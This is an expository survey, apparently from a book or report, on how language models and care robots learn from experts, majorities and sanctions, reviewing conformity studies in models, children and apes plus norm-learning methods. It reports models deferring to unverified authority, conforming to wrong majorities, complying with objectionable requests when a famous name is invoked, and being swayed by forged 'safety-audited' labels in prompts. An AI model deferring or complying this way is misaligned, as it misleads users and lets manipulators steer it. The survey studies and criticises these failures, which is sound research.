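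Deferring to an expert can help as well as hurt. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". The higher the supposed expert's rank, the more the models tended to follow the suggestion, right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without a suggestion. A correct suggestion from a board-certified physician raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 36. A wrong suggestion from a first-year student lowered it by only 2.

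If real physicians were right 90% of the time, and were no more likely to err on the questions the model found hard, this deference would raise the model's accuracy to about 85%. It is dangerous because the model accepts the title without checking it, and becomes more confident in its answer when the expert is wrong.

Newer models differ widely in how often a claim of authority changes their answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 switched to that answer on 44.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 87.5% for Grok 4.20 and 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The note didn't name the source or explain who had verified it.

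GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 hardly reacted when a user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that developers' work to stop models from simply agreeing with users doesn't protect against deference to outside sources. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra could weaken one of these tendencies by altering the model's internal activity while leaving much of the other in place.

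Models can also defer to one another. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate how positive a film review was, see each other's ratings and revise their own. When both were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the one labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the one labelled a senior expert did so in 24%. With equal labels, the figures were 44% and 43%. In a pilot study, credentials alone had little effect, but the labels worked when the instructions also specified whose judgement should take precedence. The experiment may therefore show obedience to instructions more than respect for status.

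Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and concluded that ability outweighs status. The evidence for this is weak. With equal labels, the stronger model gave way in 76% of trials and the weaker one in 78%, which is little evidence that either recognised which was better. Two copies of one model may often start with the same rating and so have no reason to change it, which could explain why different models gave way more often. Labels that matched ability cut the stronger model's rate to 37%. Calling the weaker model the senior one didn't make it hold its ground.

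A famous name can also affect whether a model complies with a request. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user. It complied 32% of the time when the user said that Jim Smith, "someone who has no knowledge of AI", had assured them it would help. When the assurance came from Andrew Ng, a well-known AI developer, it complied 72% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the description of Smith as ignorant of AI rather than from Ng's fame.

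The effect was smaller in a follow-up on newer models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by asking them how to make controlled drugs. The models complied at least partly 25% of the time when a stranger asked and 35% when an authority did, in one case Marie Curie. The newer models reason before answering, which may have helped, but the request was also more serious and worded differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

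### What prestige is worth to a value learner

These tests mostly concern facts, purchases and requests, where someone can say what the model should have done. That is harder to say for norms and values, and prestige means something different for each.

Deference can be an easily observed sign of who knows the norms, but it can also help determine what the norms are. If residents look to one woman before changing the television channel, and drop a complaint once she has said it is unfair, she helps to decide the rule. A robot that ignored her would misunderstand the home's norms. The robot should still check that people defer willingly. If residents obey a care worker because he controls when they get their tea, copying him would teach the robot what he wants, which may not be what the community accepts.

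Prestige is a less reliable guide to values. Brand and colleagues point out that it can guide learners only if some people could already identify success. In the quiz, those people saw the scores. Nobody has a score for how well a nurse balances safety against independence, so her colleagues may follow her because she is charming or senior, or because she agrees with what they already believed.

Still, whom people admire is evidence of what they care about. If residents speak warmly of a nurse who always asks before she helps, the robot can learn that they value being asked. It doesn't have to copy her views on anything else, or give her answers more weight than theirs.

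When a robot is learning skills, it could use the size of a person's following as a starting guess about her accuracy. Evidence would soon outweigh this guess, so prestige would mainly affect whom the robot watches first. In the formula for track records given earlier, an unknown person starts with one imaginary right answer and one wrong one, which gives an expected accuracy of 50%. The robot could give an admired person two more imaginary right answers, raising the figure to 75%. If she then gets ten out of 20 right, her expected accuracy falls to 13/24, or 54%, compared with 50% for someone with the same results and no reputation.

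There is also a case for ignoring prestige altogether. A learner that can check results doesn't need prestige, which is hardest to trust when results can't be checked. Prestige also gives the least weight to people whom others overlook. Visitors may talk past a resident with dementia, for example, although she may know best how the staff treat her. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but say that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because lobbyists can capture institutions and marginalised people can be more credible than the official account. Attention is also easy to fake (see the later discussion of forged reputations).

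A system built on a language model already favours prominent sources without being instructed to, so adding an explicit bonus for prestige would count the same reputation twice. A designer would do better to hide names and titles when the system judges an argument or a piece of work, and reveal them only when they are needed to determine who has standing in the community.

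## Majorities and dissenters

A robot that ignores names and titles can still consider how many people do something. If six care workers knock before entering a bedroom and a seventh walks straight in, copying the six seems safer. How safe that is depends on what the robot is learning and how the six came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose seven observers are judging which of two medicines a resident takes at night. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are:

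*chance that the majority is right = 35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ = 0.71*

If seven observers judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that its members judge independently and are each right more than half the time.

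If six of the observers copied the seventh, as the newcomers all followed the first one's choice of nurse, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A shared source of error is worse. If a confusing label cuts each observer's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right 29% of the time, and adding observers lowers that figure further.

Unanimous agreement on a hard question should make a learner suspect copying. Seven independent observers who are each right 60% of the time would all agree only 3% of the time, while copiers would always agree. If a learner initially considers independence and copying equally likely, then hears seven identical answers, it should be 97% sure that the observers copied and only 61% sure that they are right. A learner that assumed independence would be 94% sure that they are right. On an easy question, independent observers would usually agree too, so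 the learner also needs some idea of how hard the question is.

Copying weakens evidence about norms less than it weakens evidence about facts. If everyone in a home knocks only because everyone else does, knocking is still the custom there.

### Conformist transmission

If 70% of care workers wash their hands and each newcomer copies one worker at random, about 70% of newcomers will wash theirs. A learner with a conformist bias adopts the majority's behaviour more often than that. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the standard formula in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985):

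*p′ = p + D × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)*

Here *p* is the share of people who behave a certain way, *p′* is the share among the next set of learners, and *D* is the strength of the bias. When *D* is 0, learners copy at random. When it is 1, they behave as if each had looked at three random people and copied the majority.

With *D* at 0.3, the share who wash their hands rises from 70% to 72.5% in one step (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.725) and reaches 91% after eight. But the last bracket is negative when fewer than half of people do something, so the same bias drives out minority behaviour, good or bad. A safer lifting technique that 40% of staff use would fall to 38.6% in one step.

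Many experiments on "conformity" don't show a conformist bias in this sense. A child who sees three people do one thing and a fourth do another would side with the majority 75% of the time just by copying one of the four at random.

### Children and other apes

Preschoolers pay attention to consensus. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) had three- and four-year-olds watch several people pick out the object that an unfamiliar word referred to. All but one picked the same object, and the children sided with the majority. Then everyone left except the dissenter and one member of the majority. These two gave conflicting names for new objects, and the children preferred to ask and believe the one from the majority.

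The children thought less of the dissenter for disagreeing with the majority, without knowing who was right. This is reasonable if the members of the majority judged independently. But if the rest of the majority had copied one member, the children were penalising the only other person who had formed her own judgement.

In *Majority-Biased Transmission in Chimpanzees and Human Children, but Not Orangutans* (2012), the psychologist Daniel Haun and colleagues showed observers three individuals who each performed the same action once, and another who performed a different action three times. Both actions were equally frequent, so the only reason to prefer one was that more individuals performed it. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees were more likely to copy the three individuals, but orangutans were not.

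The species differed more when the majority contradicted what an individual had already learned. In *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers; Other Great Apes Stick With What They Know* (2014), two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans each found their own way to solve a problem and then watched peers use another way. The children switched about half the time, and the apes almost never did. The children had little practical reason to switch, since their own method already worked. They switched much more often when their peers were still in the room.

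A majority's influence is limited, though. In the expert-or-majority study described earlier, older children showed no general preference for three people over one skilled person.

### Knowing better or fitting in

Psychologists have distinguished two reasons for conforming since a 1955 paper by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. People may follow others because they think the others may know better, which is called informational conformity, or to be accepted or avoid conflict, which is called normative conformity. The children who switched mainly while their peers were present were probably trying, at least partly, to fit in.

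*Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (Haun and Tomasello, 2011) separated public conformity from private belief more directly. Four-year-olds often went along with three peers who had just given an obviously wrong answer aloud. A follow-up showed that the children had changed only their public answers and still privately held the right one.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the best-known evidence from adults. Each participant had to say which of three lines matched another line, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants gave the group's answer about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one actor gave the right answer.

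A single ally changes the count very little, so such a large drop is hard to explain by information alone. In the medicine example, seven independent observers who agree make their answer about 17 times as likely as the alternative, and six against one still make it nearly eight times as likely. An ally makes disagreeing less embarrassing, although having one may also reassure people that they can trust their own eyes.

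A value learner should therefore be careful about where it asks questions. If a robot asks residents in the common room whether they like the new mealtimes, it may learn only what they are willing to say in front of each other. Their answers can be useful evidence of a norm but are poor evidence of what each resident wants.

Language models can also respond to social pressure on questions that have no correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), models took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people about whether to display an apple or a banana. The researchers gave each model a private preference, told it that some colleagues preferred the other fruit, and asked for its vote.

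Four of the six models went along with their colleagues more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote alone, but conformed more when the vote would count in its performance review or when it would keep working with the same people. Llama 3.1 8B hardly conformed under any condition, even when the others had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting. The other five models followed these better-informed colleagues more, so they also showed informational conformity.

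Four of the six models were more likely to agree with a speaker whom others had backed in earlier meetings. In three of the six, some of that influence carried over to a stranger merely because the stranger wore a shirt of the same colour, though one model reacted the opposite way.

These results show that a sentence about who is watching can change a model's vote, but not that the model wants to be liked. It may only be predicting how a person in that meeting would vote. The researchers ran each test 120 times, but they set most of the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little evidence. Bito and colleagues also found that the two kinds of pressure changed the early layers of one model in different directions. That fits with two separate mechanisms, but any two sentences with different meanings might also change those layers in different directions.

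### Group labels, allies and credentials

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues tested whether who makes up a majority affects a model's answers. They used 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line experiment. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. In a new conversation, they then showed the model scripted answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer without any reasons.

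Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then labelled the participants in one of three ways: as members of a Blue or a Green group, as AI systems or humans, or as models from the tested model's own family or from the GPT family. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when the others shared their group and 7.6% when they didn't.

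| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's group | Same, with one correct outsider | Wrong majority from the other group | Same, with one correct member of the model's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 22.5% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 21.6% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Average | 16.7% | 21.4% | 7.6% | 5.2% |

The colours had the largest effect, although they don't indicate who is likely to be right. The models clearly discounted every outside group except a human majority. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to take people seriously, or that models already treat unlabelled participants as human.

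The results for allies are more worrying. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference. But when the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, adding the ally raised the rate at which the model adopted the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. If six AI reviewers wrongly approve a piece of work and a human objects, a model may therefore side with the AI reviewers more often than if nobody had objected.

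Even without labels, one ally didn't reduce conformity on average. The models conformed 14.1% of the time with an ally and 13.3% without one. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until its supporters were nearly outnumbered.

Safety credentials had a stronger effect than ordinary group labels. When the prompt labeled the wrong majority "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", models adopted its answer 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when the prompt labeled it unaligned or unaudited. (These figures average the two wordings, and the prompt didn't specify whether the model itself had the credential.) If one participant without the credential gave the right answer, conformity to the credentialed majority rose to 28.6%. The credentials needed no proof, so anyone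 who can write one into a prompt can increase the majority's influence and make a correct objection strengthen conformity to the wrong answer.

Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also shrank the group effects, with conformity at 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group. Neither figure differs significantly from 6.7%, but the two still differ significantly from each other, so Soffer and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that reasoning neutralises the bias. With reasoning, though, a correct outsider no longer made the models' answers worse on average.

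Group membership affects people in the same direction as models, but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues use as their comparison, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's group and fell to 8% when it didn't. The models' lower rates don't show that they are more independent than people, because the tasks were different. Models conformed more on tasks that were harder for them, and on the line task five of the 12 exceeded the human rate of 32%. All 12 models predate the current generation, which usually reasons before answering, so the figures with reasoning are probably the better guide to newer systems, except where a company turns reasoning off to save money.

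### How many people it takes

As a majority grows, some models change their answers abruptly rather than in proportion to its size. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI. They told each model what it had supposedly answered before and what percentage of its ten peers disagreed, then asked for a final answer.

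The chance that a model switched its answer followed an S-shaped curve as more of its peers disagreed, starting low, then rising steeply, then levelling off near certainty. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o mini, tested on a narrower set of questions, switched at about 40% to 50%, so a minority could sometimes change its answer. Both models are now old, but a fixed threshold would be a weakness in any model, because someone could add just enough disagreeing peers to cross it.

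The threshold also depended on the question. When asked whether it *valued* green energy, Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" only if 85% of its peers disagreed, but 63% were enough to move it from "no" to "yes". For questions about positive *feelings*, the pattern reversed, with 63% needed to move it to "no" and 93% to move it to "yes". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare this to human biases such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation is that the model already leaned towards one answer. For example, developers often train chatbots to deny having feelings, which would make "no" hard to shift. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers assigned the earlier answers.

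A model can also follow a crowd whose choices reveal nothing about the crowd's preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, and so on. Anyone who cared only about the amount would do the same, so these choices are no evidence that people like Tenits. Yet both models then favored a guaranteed payment more when it was in Tenits. The effect was about as strong as when people had accepted a smaller amount to get the currency they liked.

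Inferring preferences correctly requires comparing how probable each choice is under different preferences. Someone who slightly prefers Tenits and someone with no preference are about equally likely to take 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, so that choice should barely change the estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this comparison. A language model given the statement "people chose Tenits" may not, and a care robot built on one could infer that residents love the soup when their only alternative was to go hungry.

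The number of people being copied also made no difference to the models. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed them how participants in an invented experiment had responded to a series of gambles. The models copied the participants' caution or boldness just as strongly with 43 participants as with 10,583. If 60% of a random sample of 43 accept a gamble, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. With 10,583 people, the range is 59% to 61%. Both samples give the same best guess about what people do, so a learner with no other information might reasonably treat them alike. But these models could calculate the value of each gamble themselves, and should have given that calculation more weight when the sample was small.

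### The cost of resisting

Telling a model to stand firm has a price, because its peers are sometimes right. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, express the trade-off as a formula:

*change in accuracy = share of answers wrong at first × share of those corrected − share right at first × share of those abandoned*

For example, a model that is right 70% of the time on its own might correct 40% of its wrong answers after seeing its peers' answers and abandon 20% of its right ones. It would gain 12 percentage points and lose 14, so its accuracy would fall to 68%.

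Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that the losses tend to be larger. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When the peers were unanimously right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7%.

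The comparison exaggerates the asymmetry. Three of the six peers in the divided group gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already ahead. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right (98.2%) or wrong (95.5%). It looks easier to mislead mainly because the divided group had already helped it so much. Right peers had the larger effect on another model, Mistral 7B. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder. The results support the more modest conclusion that these models often can't tell a right majority from a wrong one.

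Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how several remedies for conformity trade off resistance against receptivity in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right. The table shows how each remedy changed the two measures on a broad multiple-choice exam, averaged over 23 open-weight models.

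| Remedy | Resistance (percentage points) | Receptivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a dissenter with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Simplifying how the prompt presents the peers' answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Telling the model that it is an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Asking it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Asking it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
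| Asking it to work through the question first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Reflection produced the most resistance to wrong majorities, but it lowered receptivity to right ones by almost two points for each point of resistance gained. It therefore helps overall only if the model is right and the majority wrong about twice as often as the reverse. In a group of competent, independent peers, reflection would probably do more harm than good.

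Working through the question was the only remedy that didn't lower receptivity on this exam, though its overall gains in resistance and receptivity weren't statistically significant. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, it clearly raised both resistance (by 7.2 points) and receptivity (by 9.6), because models could often derive the answer and so had evidence that didn't come from their peers. It made little difference in subjects that depend on memory. On harder science questions, which the models rarely solved, it raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did.

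In this study, a correct dissenter cut conformity on the exam from 22.8% to 15.3%, whereas Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit. The difference may come from the size of the models and the groups. Hussain and Nielbo tested no model below 14 billion parameters, and the larger models in Soffer and colleagues' study also benefited slightly. Hussain and Nielbo's unanimous groups also had four members instead of seven, so one dissenter counted for more.

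Training can change how models respond to peers' answers, but it hasn't stopped those answers from lowering their accuracy. Song, Pala and colleagues trained five models for a quiz in which they could see other players' answers. Training on examples of correct answers raised the share of mistakes the models corrected by about 7 percentage points, but lowered the share of right answers they kept by 16 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers kept most of the gain without the loss. The best version still did worse with peers, getting 60.7% right compared with 65.6% alone. According to the paper's abstract, this version was more easily swayed than the untrained models, but the results section describes the two as comparable.

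The models were also swayed more by peers that had agreed with them before. The quiz measured a peer's past "reliability" by how often it had agreed with the model, whether or not the model was right. When peers pushed a plausible wrong answer, one 14-billion-parameter model kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it in earlier rounds, and 54.0% if they had always agreed. Past agreement is a poor reason to trust people, because those who have always agreed with a learner may share its mistakes.

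A robot learning norms can rarely work out the answer by reasoning alone. It can't tell whose chair it is by examining the chair, for example. It needs evidence beyond the group's stated opinion. It can ask people separately, before they hear one another's answers, as Soffer and colleagues recommend for groups of AI systems. It can also record where each person got their information, and count ten people who heard a rule from the same manager as one source. Later sections discuss how much weight to give an expert against such a count, and majorities that someone has manufactured.

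Dissenters deserve attention even when the majority is probably right. If six workers say that a resident likes her door open and one says she likes it closed, the robot can ask the seventh why. He may be wrong, or he may be the only one who works nights and so the only one who sees what she prefers then.

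## Separating a community's norms from its members' habits

Counting how many people do something shows a robot what is common, but not what the community requires. Six care workers who all knock before entering a bedroom may also all leave their empty cups on the same windowsill. Nobody would mind if a newcomer left her cup on the table, but someone would soon object if she entered a bedroom without knocking. A robot that can't distinguish rules from habits may waste effort copying where people leave their cups, or treat knocking as optional and walk in on someone.

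Children have to do the same sorting, and they often copy more than they need to.

### Copying actions that do nothing

In psychology, over-imitation means copying an action that visibly does nothing to achieve the goal. In a well-known 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, as Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe it, three- and four-year-olds and chimpanzees watched someone open a puzzle box. When the box was opaque, both copied the procedure faithfully. When it was transparent and they could see that one action had no effect, the chimpanzees left that action out, but the children still performed it.

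Adults over-imitate even more than children. This may not be a problem, because copying every step lets people benefit from steps they don't understand. A cook can make good bread by following a recipe without knowing why the dough has to rest, and might skip that step if they dropped everything that seemed pointless.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why children copy useless actions. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children who watch an adult operate an unfamiliar object mistake the adult's useless actions for part of how it works. The children they studied often kept copying those actions under time pressure, and even after direct warnings.

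The psychologist Harriet Over (2013) favours a social account, in which children copy partly to be like other people and get on with them (affiliation).

Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argued in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (2011) that children see the useless action as a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) explain that children know the action doesn't help produce the result, but see it as an essential part of a larger activity. Blowing out the candles is part of serving a birthday cake in the same way, although it doesn't change how the cake tastes.

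The explanations make different predictions about what a child will do when someone else skips the useless action and gets the prize anyway.

| Explanation | Does the child think the action is needed to get the prize? | Should the child object when someone else skips it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | Yes | No, though the child may be surprised that the prize appeared |
| Affiliation | No | No, because the child's own wish to be like the adult places no duty on others |
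| Norm learning | No | Yes, because that isn't how people do it |

In the usual test (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018), an adult demonstrates the procedure, the child takes a turn, and then a puppet does. When the puppet skips the useless action, children often tell it, unprompted, that it has made a mistake. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children objected more when the adult had presented the action as part of the method. These objections are good evidence for norm learning, because neither of the other explanations gives a child a reason to correct a puppet.

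Children's opinions of the useless actions are also evidence against the explanation that they copy them because they think the actions are necessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports an experiment with familiar objects, which children should have had little trouble understanding. Even so, 62% of the children over-imitated at least once, and older children did so more. Children who copied an unnecessary action later rated it as more irrational than children who hadn't copied it did.

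Causal mistakes probably still contribute to over-imitation. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which an adult circled a bottle with string, which did nothing, and then used a pipe cleaner to hook out the reward. Children over-imitated less than in studies where the adult used one tool for both actions. They may assume that a tool that works is useful every time the adult uses it.

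In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults over-imitated without knowing they were in an experiment and without interacting with the person they copied. Affiliation, or a wish to please that person, can hardly explain this. The researchers lean towards a causal explanation, but a norm would also fit the result, since people often keep to a custom when nobody is looking.

### When children stop copying

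Children copy more selectively than the puzzle-box experiment suggests, so an engineer may be able to learn from how they do it. In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied a useless action less often when it destroyed a valuable object belonging to the experimenter. The children could weigh the action against the damage, which suggests they didn't think they needed it to get the prize.

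Children will sometimes copy an adult even when they have to give something up to do it. In an experiment by Zhao (2023), children copied an adult who stacked materials into a tower and collected marshmallows. When the adult had presented the tower as the goal, children put finishing it ahead of getting the reward. What children will give up seems to depend on what they think the activity is for.

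Children also notice when some people skip an action. Evans et al. (2018) showed four- to six-year-olds several demonstrators and varied how many of them performed a useless action. The children tended to follow the majority, but not when the majority performed the useless action. An action that most people perform is a better candidate for a norm than one person's quirk, but these children had also seen people skip the action and succeed. If nobody complained, that was evidence that no rule required it.

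### What a complaint adds

A community upholds its norms with sanctions, so a learner can use people's reactions to each other's behavior as well as the behavior itself. Seeing an act punished points the learner to a specific rule, whereas seeing people comply only narrows the list of rules the community might have.

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence is worth:

*probability of a rule after an observation ∝ its probability before × the chance of that observation if the rule holds*

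Suppose a robot knows that the common room has exactly one of three rules about the television: nobody changes the channel during a programme, only residents change it, or whoever changes it asks the room first. It starts by giving each rule a probability of one third. It assumes that people follow the real rule nine times in ten and comply with each of the other two by chance, half the time. After each observation, the robot multiplies each rule's probability by 0.9 if the act complied with that rule, or by 0.1 if the act broke it. It then scales the three results so that they add up to 100%.

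| What the robot sees | Not during a programme | Residents only | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A resident changes the channel between programmes without asking | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| A nurse asks the room, then changes it between programmes | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| A resident asks, then changes it during a programme (reactions ignored) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The same act, counting the groans that follow it | 89% | 6% | 6% |

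The last two rows are alternative ways to treat the same event. When a robot that looks only at behaviour sees someone break the leading rule, its confidence in that rule falls back to its starting level. A robot that also hears the groans becomes more confident in the rule than it was before the violation. The last row assumes that people groan at 80% of violations and at 5% of permitted acts, so a groan is 16 times as likely if the act broke a rule. This outweighs the evidence from the violation itself, which was nine times as likely if the rule didn't exist.

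Silence is informative too. If nobody had groaned, the probability of the first rule would have fallen to about 10%.

The groans were this useful because the resident broke only one of the possible rules. If she had also failed to ask, the groans would have fitted two rules equally well. Groans are even less useful if people groan at someone they dislike, or if the robot hears the groans a minute later and can't tell what caused them.

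### Learning rules by watching alone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, applied the same reasoning to many rules at once, but without any sanctions. Their agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river and earn rewards by eating apples. Fewer apples grow as the river gets dirtier. The rules include prohibitions, such as a ban on picking apples in someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted.

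A newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same rules and otherwise pursues their own interests. The best evidence of a rule is therefore an agent passing up something it would want, for example by walking around a neighbour's apples. The newcomer works out how valuable each action would be to the other agent if a rule held, and uses the usual inverse reinforcement learning model to turn these values into action probabilities. It then updates its belief in the rule with the formula above.

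In the main test, three experienced agents followed five rules, and the newcomer considered 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. It was least sure that farmers had to pay the cleaner, giving that rule an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, and the newcomer treated these failures as evidence against the rule.

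The newcomer's main fault was believing in rules that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules, on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, and only 6% were when the community had just one rule. For instance, it decided that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so it never saw anyone move in those conditions. Similarly, if the cleaner in a home mops before anyone is up, a care robot might conclude that walking on wet floors is forbidden.

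To save time, the newcomer judged each candidate rule separately, as if it were the only one, which made this worse. A cleaner who responds to 30% pollution also responds to 40%, so the newcomer could accept both thresholds as separate rules. In the television example, evidence for one of the three rules makes the others less probable. Judging candidates separately removes this effect, so the newcomer can accept several rules to explain behaviour that needs only one.

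In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because every agent demonstrated it all the time. The obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Only two agents held each role, so a new cleaner had a single older one to learn from. A care home with high staff turnover could similarly lose a rule that rarely applies, and a robot that learned by watching would contribute to the loss.

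Agents that started without any rules also came to agree on some. Each one followed rules it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that those rules existed. Many of the resulting rules were pointless. A group of robots that learned from one another in this way could adopt customs that no person ever wanted.

### Finding out whose rulings count

Many communities have someone who settles what the rule is, such as the resident who has the final say about the television. If a robot can identify her, it can ask her about situations it has never seen. It also has to recognise when everyone ignores a notice or a person who claims authority.

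In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) added a component for this to an agent based on GPT-4. The agent joins a farming community where one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The other agents are scripted to criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the community would criticise an action and whether each chieftain would. It gives more weight to chieftains whose rulings match the community's criticism.

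The agent adjusts these weights with the weighted majority algorithm, which reduces a source's weight by a fixed proportion each time it is wrong. If each mistake halves the weight, a chieftain who has been wrong four times keeps one sixteenth of the original weight. A chieftain whom nobody obeys soon stops affecting what the agent does.

In one experiment, the only chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but the community picked something else and criticised those who obeyed. With five other agents present, the agent with the module almost stopped picking apples, while an ordinary GPT-4 agent kept picking many. In another experiment, the whole community followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module made the approved choice at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the ordinary agent often didn't settle on it.

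Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. An agent that just picked whatever its neighbours were picking would also have passed both tests. Knowing who has authority becomes valuable when a ruling changes, because the agent can then follow the new ruling before it has seen anyone else do so. The reported experiments don't include such a change.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their newcomer a list of possible rules, but a real newcomer also has to think of the possibilities. Language models have to do this in NormGym, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026. The model controls a newcomer in a grid laid out as a café, where scripted agents order, sit down and leave. A hidden rule applies to everyone. Anyone who breaks it still completes the action, but loses points and is marked with a red X for one step.

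All 50 rules are arbitrary, so models can't succeed by recalling familiar customs. Some forbid agents to use a certain door or enter a certain area. Others set when agents may move, what shape a queue takes, or where agents may sit based on their shirt colour.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At least one other agent there doesn't know the rule, so the newcomer sees violations it can learn from. After each step, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the rule. The researchers then test it in new situations where it can no longer revise that guess and the shortest route always breaks the rule. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes its whole task without breaking the rule.

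| Joint success in the café | Doors and areas | Movement | Queues | Sharing | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human runs | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |

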